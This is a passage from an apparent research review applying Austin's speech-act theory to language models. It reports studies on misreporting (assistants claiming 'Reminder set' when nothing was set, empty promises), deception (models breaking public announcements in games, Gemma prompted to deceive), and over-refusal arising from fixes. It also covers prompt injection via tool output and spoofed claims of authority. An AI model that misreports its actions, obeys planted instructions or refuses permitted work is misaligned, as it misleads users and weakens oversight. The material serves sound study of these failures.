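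Four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the rule no more than half of the time after a single contrary answer. Claude Opus 4.6 fell to that level after 16 contrary answers, while Llama 3.3 70B still followed the rule 95% of the time after 50. These figures are for rules that required one fixed phrase. Models more often followed rules that called for varied answers, such as translating each question into Russian, averaging 43% compliance against 27% for fixed-phrase rules. A follow-up with three models suggested that variety in the answers mattered more than whether the model had to engage with the question.

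The content of the rule mattered too. After contrary examples, Claude Opus 4.6 kept to true or helpful-sounding phrases, such as "I love being helpful", 87% of the time on average, but kept to their opposites, such as "I hate being helpful", 6% of the time. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's compliance with the varied rules from 57% to 92%. Hermes-4 sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

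Camassa and Shiller tested a request, not a stipulation, and the contrary examples appeared as the model's own replies, which may influence it differently from other text. The results therefore apply to redefinitions only by analogy. But they show that an explicit statement at the start of a conversation can gradually lose its effect without anyone withdrawing it.

### Broken convention or weighed evidence?

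Austin's theory implies that using a word contrary to its stated definition violates the definition, but that only a retraction cancels it. Goworek and Dubossarsky found that a single contrary use could be enough to cancel a definition for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

The relative sizes of the effects are also not what we would expect if the redefinition worked as a convention. "The letter came by post" breaks the rule that "letter" means "mouse", but it only weakened the redefinition. "The mouse eats crumbs" reversed the model's preference, even though the redefinition still allowed a mouse to be called a mouse. People don't normally treat a definition as void until someone has used it. This counts against saving the theory with Austin's condition of complete execution, under which one could say that a definition is incomplete until the text uses it.

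The results make more sense if the model treats each sentence as evidence about which word will come next, as in the Bayesian account. "The mouse eats crumbs" is direct evidence of what this text calls the animal, while "The letter came by post" is only indirect evidence. After the redefinition, the average probabilities of 59% and 2% put the odds in favour of "letter" at roughly 30 to 1. To reverse that preference, a sentence must be more than 30 times as likely in a text that calls the animal a mouse as in one that calls it a letter. This is plausible, since a text that really used "letter" for mice would rarely contain such a sentence. Compliance also fell gradually in Camassa and Shiller's experiment, which fits accumulating evidence better than a convention that either holds or does not.

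The evidence account has weaknesses. Without a redefinition, "The letter eats crumbs" had almost no effect, although it should be strong evidence of a new meaning. Perhaps new meanings are so rare in ordinary text that a slip or a joke remains the more likely explanation. The account also doesn't explain why one model stops following a rule after a single contrary answer and another still follows it after 50. Training in following instructions probably accounts for some of this difference. Camassa and Shiller compared three stages in the training of one open model, OLMo 3.1, and found that the stage that taught it to prefer better replies increased resistance the most.

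"Weighed evidence" describes these results better than "broken convention", though repetition could explain part of the reversal. Goworek and Dubossarsky did not test an explicit retraction, such as "Ignore that definition", which would provide the decisive comparison. Austin's distinction between cancelling a definition and violating it would have a counterpart in the model's output if a retraction restored the old meaning much more reliably than a casual use of "mouse" did, but not if the two worked equally well.

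## Does a text gain authority by claiming it?

Unlike a definition, a claim such as "this message outranks the others" should succeed only if its author has the standing to make it. For a language model, the nearest thing to standing is a message's role label, so researchers can test a claim of authority by varying the label and the wording separately.

### How developers assign authority

*IH-Challenge* (2026), which presents a dataset for training models on the instruction hierarchy, turns the ranking of messages into a procedure. The procedure goes from the highest-ranking message to the lowest and tracks which replies are still acceptable. If a system message requires an answer in JSON, a data format, a user's request for plain prose cannot make prose acceptable again. But if the user asks for a short answer, a short JSON reply satisfies both messages.

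A written ranking of messages has no effect until training teaches the model to respond to the labels. Developers therefore train models on conflicts whose correct outcome they know. In one kind of IH-Challenge task, a high-ranking message forbids a word or requires the model to keep a PIN secret, a lower-ranking message is written to override it, and a program checks the reply. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) adds conflicts between two goals, which earlier training sets lacked, and trains models on 9,544 pairs of replies, one better than the other.

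This arrangement resembles Austin's requirement that the appropriate people perform the act. A user who types "I am the administrator" lacks the position that the act requires, like a purser who conducts a wedding. But a model that accepts the void claim may produce exactly the output that a valid claim would have produced, whereas a void wedding stays void even if every guest believes in it.

### Claimed and delegated authority

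A message can have more authority than its label normally carries if a higher-ranking message delegates authority to it. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a system message that tells an assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker. The checker's verdict arrives as tool output, normally the lowest rank, but the assistant should obey it because the system message delegated that authority. A document that merely describes itself as an authoritative decision gains no authority by arriving through the same channel.

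Some models register this difference internally. *CounterSteer* (2026), a study of defences against planted instructions, found a pattern of activity inside models that accompanies such instructions. The pattern was weak or absent when the legitimate context had told the model to follow the document. Merely mentioning instructions did not have this effect. Models differed in how they responded to authority that a text only claimed. gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, complied more as the claims became stronger, while Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air complied most at a level below the strongest.

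A speaker's standing can also depend on what the declaration is about, just as only the person who received a promise can release the speaker from it. In *Standing, Not Truth* (2026), an AI agent chooses between software packages based on their registry descriptions. A developer may describe their own package but has no standing to declare a rival's package frozen. The agent still treated such a declaration as a fact about the rival, and telling it who was speaking did not solve the problem.

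Even real authority does not make a statement true. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) reports that when a false claim came from an authenticated source with delegated authority, Claude chose the action the claim supported 33 to 42 percentage points more often. The increase was similar for true claims, so the authority made Claude rely on the claim more without helping it tell true from false.

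### Credentials and stated precedence

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* compared two ways of giving a model status. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, each rated the same film review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). They then received information about each other's status, saw both ratings and could revise their own. A copy counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01.

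In a pilot where the prompts described the copies' credentials and expertise, the lower-status copy deferred only 6 percentage points more often than the higher-status one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). In the main experiment, the prompts called one copy a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement takes precedence. Over about 500 trials, the junior deferred 59% of the time and the senior 24%, a gap of 35 points. With equal status, the two copies had deferred at almost the same rate (44% and 42.5%), so these prompts made the junior defer more and the senior defer less.

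The thesis concludes that a model treats credentials as information about expertise, but a statement of precedence as an instruction about how to weigh two opinions. This is plausible, although the two wordings were used in different stages of the research, and a non-significant result in a pilot does not prove that credentials have no effect. The titles also appeared in the copies' system prompts, so they came from a source entitled to assign ranks. The experiment therefore shows that a model responds to status assigned by an entitled source, but not that the senior copy could have gained the same deference by announcing its own seniority to its partner.

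When GPT-4.1-nano worked with the older GPT-3.5-turbo, giving GPT-4.1-nano the senior title reduced its deference from 76% to 37%, but giving GPT-3.5-turbo that title left both models deferring about three-quarters of the time. The thesis suggests that the models had some implicit sense of their relative ability. A simpler explanation is that the titles had no effect on GPT-3.5-turbo, since it deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its status.

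Models can also apply a ranking that consists only of numbers. Laddha and colleagues labelled conflicting instructions with priorities from 1 to 6 and stated that the lower number wins. Counting only replies that followed one of the instructions, the largest Qwen3.5 model chose the right one 76% of the time without reasoning first and 95% with reasoning. The smallest model was right only about half the time either way.

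### What does the system channel add?

A model that follows a system message may be responding to its label, its wording or its position. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tried to isolate the label with 41 pairs of incompatible rules about formatting, language and style, such as JSON against plain prose. In the conflict condition, one rule was in the system message and the other in the user message. In the control condition, both were in the user message. The researchers also swapped the rules, so that each appeared in both positions. Their measure, the System Authority Delta, is

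SAD = P(system rule wins | separate channels) − P(first rule wins | both in the user message).

If only the wording mattered, SAD would be zero. Every model obeyed at least 94% of the time when only one rule was present, so an inability to follow the rules cannot explain the results.

SAD was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B, so the system channel gave a rule far more weight than its wording alone did. Two smaller models from the same family scored +0.19 and −0.03. The older Gemma-3-27B scored +0.02, probably because its chat format has no system role and adds system text to the user's turn. The experiment compares finished models, so it does not show which part of training made Gemma-4-31B respond to the channel.

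Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, scored −0.29 and followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. The number of messages may explain this result better than any weakening effect of the system label. *How Language Models Choose Sides* used one message in its control condition and two in its conflict condition. The first of two conflicting instructions usually wins within one message, but in Laddha and colleagues' tests it won 20 to 61 percentage points less often when the two were in separate messages. If the first rule won 80% of conflicts within a message but 45% across messages, a model that ignored labels entirely would have a SAD of −0.35.

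Laddha and colleagues compared real and claimed standing more directly. They put the same operator policy in either a real system message or a user message, and in both cases a line of text identified it as the operator's. For the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy, the real channel was a developer message. When the policy came last, these models followed it in 88% of decided conflicts if it was in the developer message, and in 54% to 63% if it was in the labelled user message. The label alone had some effect, but considerably less than the real channel.

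On the Qwen models, the real channel did worse overall than the labelled user text. The difference was largest when the model had to call a tool or write a file, and in those tasks the gpt-oss models also did worse with the real channel if the policy came first. But chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so moving the policy there changed its position relative to those descriptions. In formatting tasks, which involved no tools, no model did worse with the real channel.

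### Majorities and verified sources

Llama-3.1-8B responds more consistently to social cues than to the system message. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tested the model on conflicts between a system message and a user message, and on conflicts within a single user message between an instruction backed by a majority and one backed by a minority. Zeng then estimated how much each instruction contributed to the first token of the reply. When the two instructions pushed in opposite directions, the majority's instruction prevailed 72% of the time and the system's only 11%.

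The comparison changes the number of messages as well as the cue, and the first token is only a rough guide to the whole reply. It also concerns Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest SAD of the eight models that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested. Still, it suggests that this model learned more about which sources to treat as authoritative from ordinary text, where majorities and experts are common, than from training on role labels.

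Newer models also give considerable weight to a source that merely sounds authoritative. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source. In seven of the eight models, all but Gemini-3.1-Pro, the note overturned 45% to 88% of answers that had been correct without it. In the five open models, a hedged attribution to a source had the weakest effect and a verified one the strongest. Every version named the same wrong answer, so the presence of that answer in the context cannot explain the difference. In most models, the note also had more effect than a user who claimed to be an expert.

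These notes seem to contradict the status pilot, in which credentials hardly mattered, but the tasks differed. A trivia question has a definite answer that a source might know better than the model, while a film review has no single correct rating and the model could always reread it. The note works by persuading the model, which Austin would call a perlocutionary effect, and this doesn't require the authority to give commands.

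Labelling a source as untrusted reduces its influence but doesn't remove it. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tasks such as handling a customer's order and added a sentence in favour of the wrong action. They labelled the sentence as trusted in one run and untrusted in another, keeping everything else the same. The trusted version lowered the model's support for the right action by 2.08 on a log-odds scale, and the untrusted version lowered it by 1.10. The agent's final action differed between the two versions in 5.4% of cases.

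### How well do leading models follow the ranking?

The best models now follow the instruction hierarchy in nearly all tests. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. Some conflicts were between a system message and a user's request, and others were between a user's task and an instruction in tool output. The tool-output instructions represent text planted in places such as web pages and emails. The table shows how often some of the models followed the higher-ranking instruction.

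| Model | System against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Stating in the system message that tool output is untrusted raised the average for tool conflicts from 63% without a warning to 76% with a detailed one. Such a warning is a declaration by a source with standing, but its effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 improved from 31% to 89%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35%. The average also depended on how the lower-ranking instruction was presented. It fell from 75% for the plainest of four presentations to 64% for the most elaborate, although Grok 4.20 resisted the most elaborate one best.

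The language of an instruction should not affect its rank, but for most models it does. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, compared models' performance with and without a conflicting lower-ranking instruction. GPT-5 kept more than 96% of its conflict-free score regardless of which of six languages the higher-ranking instruction was in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 71% when that instruction was in English and 56% when it was in Chinese.

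A model that scores high on these tests may still accept some unsupported claims to authority. GPT 5.4 almost always ignored orders in tool output, but it was one of the seven models that a note about a verified source could mislead. The instruction hierarchy covers which orders a model should obey, so a model can follow it fully and still believe a false statement from a low-ranking source.

### Standing or wording?

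One interpretation of these results is that models recognise standing, but imperfectly. Another is that they follow whatever wording most resembles an instruction, and often follow official messages because those are worded like instructions.

The gpt-oss results support the first interpretation, since the same text, when it came last, won more often from the real developer channel. Gemma-4-31B's high SAD supports it too. Some failures also occur after a model has worked out the ranking correctly. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, examined the written reasoning of three models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures in safety tests mostly came after correct reasoning about which instruction should win. In another test, a system message told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. The model obeyed the system message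 62% of the time with one exchange between the two messages and never with eight. When asked whether the instructions conflicted, it answered almost perfectly at any distance.

The best evidence for the second interpretation comes from inside the models. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that four open models represent text that sounds like a certain role much as they represent text that really has that role. But resemblance to an instruction cannot be the whole explanation, because Kumar and Chopra's notes gave no order and still changed the answers.

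An experiment could separate the two interpretations by varying standing and wording independently. Suppose a user asks for dates in one format, but a style sheet that arrives as tool output uses another. The experimenter adds one sentence giving the style sheet the final say on dates, places it in either the system message or the style sheet, and words it as either a plain statement or a command.

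| Where the sentence is | Wording | Winner if standing decides | Winner if wording decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | Statement | Style sheet | User |
| System message | Command | Style sheet | Style sheet |
| Style sheet | Statement | User | User |
| Style sheet | Command | User | Style sheet |

The first and last rows separate the interpretations. Researchers would need to keep the sentence's position and the number of messages constant, which is possible with models that accept a system message late in the conversation, such as gpt-oss and Qwen 3. They would also need runs without the sentence, in case the model tends to use one date format anyway.

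Existing results suggest the answer will differ between models. Models trained thoroughly on the hierarchy, such as Claude Opus 4.6, should mostly match the "standing" column. Qwen 3 235B, which followed instructions in tool output in about 95% of tests, may choose the style sheet in all four rows, because it might treat the style sheet's own date format as an instruction.

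## Do a model's own promises and earlier answers bind what it does next?

OpenAI's ranking gives a model's own earlier replies no authority. But they remain in the context, so they can influence what the model writes next, even if they contain no promises and nobody has asked the model to be consistent.

### How one answer shifts the next

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this influence in 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each conversation contained two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question and compared the log-odds L of a "Yes" to the second:

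coupling = L(second Yes | first Yes) − L(second Yes | first No).

The two conversations differed only in that one word, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer. In 21 of the models, switching the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the change was 71 points. Even the two largest models shifted by 6 and 12 points.

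The first answer did not always shift the second in the same direction. Some reversals make sense, because someone who calls chess a sport has less reason to call it mainly a hobby. But training and instructions also affected the direction. Armstrong tested three models before and after training to follow instructions, and the share of pairs that moved in the same direction fell from 63–93% to 44–52%. In another Qwen model, this share was 12% with a system prompt to answer as a survey respondent and 81% with one to answer as a helpful assistant.

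Armstrong also looked for the attention heads responsible, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the three smallest instruction-trained models and in the models without instruction training, ten heads reproduced the whole effect. In the two largest models, the top ten reproduced only 28% to 40% of it, so the effect is spread across more heads in larger models. Each model recorded its answer in one pattern of internal activity that appeared after answers on every topic, and removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect.

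The earlier answer influenced later ones, but it was not a declaration, because it was about chess, not the model's later answers. Armstrong also varied only the answer, not who gave it, so a "Yes" from the user might have had the same effect.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Mistakes can influence later replies too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models performed a single step almost perfectly, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the runs.

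To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then tested the models at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early error did not make every later step count as wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, a clear case of self-conditioning.

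Larger models largely overcame the separate problem of long context. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a long record of wrong sums is evidence that its author is bad at sums. Sinha and colleagues similarly explain the drop as the model drifting towards a personality that makes errors.

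The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking mode on, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that developers train such models by rewarding correct results, which weakens the tendency to continue a text in its existing style. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking mode, which supports the second explanation. Prompting those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

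Serval's October 2026 follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, isolated a simpler kind of dependence. Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, processed a list of records and numbered each one. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the numbers in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and never corrected itself. When Serval put a line with the last correct number before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

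A model that writes 111 after 110 has done the step correctly from a false starting point, whereas Sinha and colleagues' models became worse at the step itself. The false number also persisted without becoming true, like a wrong product that a model copies from a document.

A single correction worked much less reliably than a repeated one. In another experiment, Serval put irrelevant text before each message, which led to counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. Repeating the correct number every time prevented all of these errors, while neutral text of the same length did not help. Serval also tried giving the correct number only once, after the first error. Of the 15 runs that had an error to correct, 4 then kept the right count, 5 went wrong again, 5 never recovered, and one ended too soon to judge. Austin's theory suggests that an explicit correction should be enough to fix the count. Here the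 model often followed its own earlier answers instead, although the irrelevant text that kept arriving may have caused some of the relapses.

### Promises with nothing behind them

A wrong number can influence the next one because both are in the same context. The promise "I'll remind you tomorrow at nine" can't help fulfil itself this way if the software will not run the model at nine. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title for promises in which an assistant says it will act after the current turn, although nothing in its tools or software could carry out the action. Such a promise is hollow, and probably an abuse in Austin's terms.

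A promise can also fail when the assistant has the means to keep it. An assistant with a scheduling tool may say "I'll remind you" and never use the tool, which Tang and colleagues call an unanchored promise. Or it may instead write "Done! Reminder set" when it has set nothing. In all these cases, the user wrongly believes the matter is taken care of, and anyone who knows the assistant's tools can detect the failure as soon as the reply appears.

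Tang and colleagues tested 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", in five setups. The assistant had no tools, basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, or the basic tools plus one of three others: a scheduler, a memory that outlasts the conversation, or a way to pass requests to human staff. When four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters had no tools and no information about when they would run, 37.2% of their replies contained an empty commitment and 8.7% claimed an action that had not happened, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. OpenAI's much more capable GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies. It usually replied that it could not do what the user wanted, or explained how the user could do it.

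The figure of 45.9% is probably too high. An automatic checker that used GPT-6.1 Sol labelled the replies, and a comparison with human labels showed that it sometimes mistook a refusal or a clarifying question for a promise. Discounting all such disagreements still leaves a failure rate of at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on which requests were used. The researchers wrote about half by hand, and these produced failures about twice as often as requests taken from voice-assistant commands. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and the smaller models is approximate, because GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own replies and ran with different settings.

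Tools reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. With a scheduler, the open models failed in 14.8% of replies. When they promised something the scheduler could have done, they omitted the necessary call 7.6% of the time, not counting replies that mainly asked the user for details. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 1.2%.

Tang and colleagues then tried three fixes on the open models. The first added a short paragraph of facts to the system prompt, such as "You run only when the user sends a message". The second instead added instructions to call the right tool or say plainly that the task was impossible. The third left the prompt unchanged and had the model rewrite any reply that failed the checker. The table shows the changes in percentage points. Over-refusal means declining a request that the assistant could have fulfilled. It cannot happen when the assistant has no tools, because it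 then cannot fulfill any of the requests.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts helped only where no promise could be kept. Once told what they could not do, many models declined openly, but models that had a scheduler were not prompted to use it. Instructions prevented more failures but also led the models to refuse reminders they could have set. Rewriting had the best balance when the assistant had a scheduler, though it raised over-refusal by 5 points when the assistant had a memory instead. Rewriting made replies more honest by removing the promise, but it never added the missing tool call, so the user still got no reminder.

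The tests ended with the reply to the request, so they don't show whether a hollow promise would count as real in later text, as Austin's theory predicts.

### Who can release a model from a promise?

Someone may want to call off a promise that an assistant can still keep. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated workplace chat. In one scenario, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final. The researchers insert the assistant's promise to do so, in the same words every time. Later, someone says not to bother, and then a program announces that the agenda is final.

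Drawing on philosophers of promising, they argue that the right to cancel a promise should depend on standing, not rank. The assistant owes the booking to Alice, so a colleague who says "don't book it" is trying to release the assistant from a promise made to someone else. Alice's manager may lack the right to do this despite outranking her, while a junior colleague has it if Alice asked them to decide.

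The argument is persuasive for promises between colleagues, but less clearly for an assistant that works for the whole organisation. A manager can't release Alice's friend from a promise to Alice, but may well be entitled to decide how the company uses its rooms. Wei and colleagues partly allow for this by giving standing to anyone the operator's policy authorises. When there was no policy, they did not score a manager's direct or hinted cancellations, because such cases have no single right answer.

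The table shows how often six models made each type of error without a policy. A release from the promise was valid only if it came from Alice or the person she had chosen. In invalid-release errors, another colleague or a bot told the model it was released, and the model dropped the promise without checking with Alice.

| Model | Dropped though nobody cancelled | Carried out after a valid release | Dropped after an invalid release |
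|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 53% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 32% | 61% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

Some models often failed to keep a promise even when nobody had cancelled it. One task explains part of this, because Alice asked for an announcement without supplying its text. Llama dropped promises about as often with an invalid release as without one, so it was probably forgetting them rather than obeying anyone.

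Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often acknowledged a cancellation but carried out the task a few turns later. The larger Qwen model and gpt-6.1-sol kept track of cancellations but accepted them too readily. When an ordinary colleague directly told them not to act, the Qwen model dropped the promise in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. The sender's rank mattered more when the message was vague. gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 86% of runs when the manager hinted that the task was no longer necessary, and in 22% when a colleague did.

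Most models also carried out a cancelled promise when a bystander told them to. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models went ahead in 67% to 100% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in only 8%.

A written policy on who may cancel largely corrected the bigger models, which began to check with Alice, but the smaller ones still carried out cancelled tasks. Reminding the models at every turn whom they owed the promise to made three of the four tested carry out cancelled tasks more often, because the reminder still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Gemma's rate rose from 53% to 74%.

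Keeping a record of whether a promise still stood helped. Wei and colleagues gave five models a ledger in which they could note promises and cancellations. Qwen3.5-9B then carried out cancelled tasks in 6% of runs instead of 67%. Without the policy, however, the models recorded invalid releases from promises as valid in 42% to 85% of runs and dropped more promises as a result. Adding the ledger to the policy raised gpt-6-luna's overall accuracy from 49% to 83%, but the gains for the other models were within the margin of error.

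Every run contained both Alice's request and the assistant's promise. A model that booked the room may have been following only the request, so the experiment doesn't show that the promise added anything.

### Announcing one thing and doing another

Games come closer to separating promises from requests, because nobody asks the players to do what they announce. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model played a ten-round game. In each round, every copy wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action.

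How often the models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke them in a game where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, but broke 61.9% in one where a single volunteer must take a loss to save the rest. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal.

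Breaking an announcement sometimes helped the other players. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama-4-Maverick broke nearly all of its announcements by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Some models also broke their announcements at sharply different rates with experience. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of that game but only 6% in the second.

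Where models broke their announcements most often, they had already planned the eventual action privately in more than 90% of cases, so the public announcement evidently did little to change the plan. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer game, where only 4.5% of the broken announcements followed an earlier plan to break them. In the rest, the model may have reacted to what the other players announced.

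Stated intentions may still affect the model's choice, because the private plan is also a stated intention. If the plan was still in the model's context when it chose, the sentence "I will order the expensive meal" may have helped cause that order and influenced the choice more than the public announcement did. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action.

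*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of single-round games, tested nine leading models with announcements that the researchers assigned. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most of them did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. In a game with two options, a model that ignored its announcement would contradict it half the time if both announcements were equally common, so the overall rate gives little sign that the announcements bound the models.

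The character a prompt assigns to a model can matter as much as the game in determining whether the model keeps its promises. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had Gemma-3-12B play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Players could send each other messages. The model broke 1.1% of its promises to cooperate when the prompt told it only to maximise its own payoff, none when told to be benevolent, and 84% when told to deceive.

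This study also compared games with and without messages. After both players had defected, messages raised the payoff-maximising players' chance of returning to cooperation from 9% to 22%. The comparison does not separate the effect of a player's own message from that of its partner's.

Apologies follow a similar pattern. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told models how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had gone, let them apologise and then had them choose again. After defecting against a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised and then cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in 73% of cases when it had apologised and 41% when it had not. After rounds in which both players had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often when it had apologised (49%) than when it had not (94%). The models chose whether to apologise,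 so whatever led to the apology may also have led to the later choice.

### When does saying "I will" make a difference?

A sentence can match a later action because it caused the action or because an earlier process had already settled both. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, looked for the moment when a choice becomes settled. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each token before the verdict, they calculated how strongly the model favoured one answer:

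δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

They counted the choice as settled once the model gave its eventual answer a probability of at least 88%, relative to the alternative, and did not switch again before stating it. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the answer was readable. It also happened before some wrong answers, so δ measures which answer the model will give, not whether that answer is correct.

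The gap can be much longer when a model reasons at length. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, gpt-oss-20b chose moves in a simple maze. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where it explicitly stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had settled before the statement, typically 523 tokens earlier. The model was usually reporting a choice it had already made when it wrote something like "I'll go left".

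Yet the text still affected the model's choice. When the researchers gave the model the maze from one decision and the reasoning from another, it gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally chosen in that maze. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability of 95% or more, inserting one sentence in favour of its second choice changed its decision in 62.5% of cases. Stating a choice may therefore add little when the model has just settled on it, but a contrary statement from outside can still overturn it.

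A model's promise, such as "I will list my sources at the end", is most likely to change its later output when the choice is still open, the promise remains in the context and the model can keep it by writing text or calling a tool. The promise to list sources can meet all three conditions. An announcement in a game often has less effect because the model has already planned something else. If the model has no way to keep a promise, as when a chatbot without a scheduler promises a reminder, the promise can affect only what the model later says about it.

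These experiments do not measure how much a model's own promise affects what it writes next, because none of them removes a promise that the model made spontaneously and leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers could collect unfinished essays in which a model has promised a list of sources without being asked for one, delete the promise from half of the copies, and let the model finish them all. They could then check whether lists of sources are rarer in the half without the promise.

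## Do statements about a model's abilities, feelings or character come true?

People often tell a language model what it is like, for example that it is a world-class translator, that a task is too hard for it or that it is calm. The study of self-fulfilling theories suggested that such statements come true only where the output depends on what the model takes to be true. Describing a model as calm can easily make it write in a calm tone, but no such description can give it knowledge it lacks. Statements that predict failure should also come true more easily than those that predict success.

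### Praise, criticism and expert titles

In *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short remarks to add to a task. Six encourage the model, such as "Your correct answer is much appreciated!", six challenge it to prove itself, and six criticise it, such as "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes." They tested the remarks on 23 tasks with three models that are now several generations old. The table shows average accuracy on the nine harder tasks.

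| Model | No remark | Encouraging | Challenging | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 26.3% | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| Vicuna | 22.7% | 24.9% | 24.2% | 24.6% |

Praise and criticism had opposite effects on GPT-3.5's ratings of its own ability, but average accuracy rose after both. If the remarks affected accuracy because of what they imply about the model's ability, accuracy should have risen after one and fallen after the other.

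Much of the GPT-3.5 result comes from one task, in which the model had to track seven objects as they changed places. Its accuracy rose from 20.4% to between 33.4% and 41.0%, depending on the kind of remark. Without this task, encouragement raises the average by 2.2 points and criticism by 0.1, while challenges lower it by 0.6.

Chen and colleagues did not test a neutral remark of similar length, so even the gain from encouragement may have nothing to do with encouragement. Wasserman and Beauchemin's placebo control shows that irrelevant text can produce a gain of this size. Unrelated word pairs helped their small French model at least as much as relevant ones. The whole gain came from two of their three tests, because on the other the score was 54.0% with every list and with no list. The comparison is only an analogy, since a list of word pairs makes no claim about ability.

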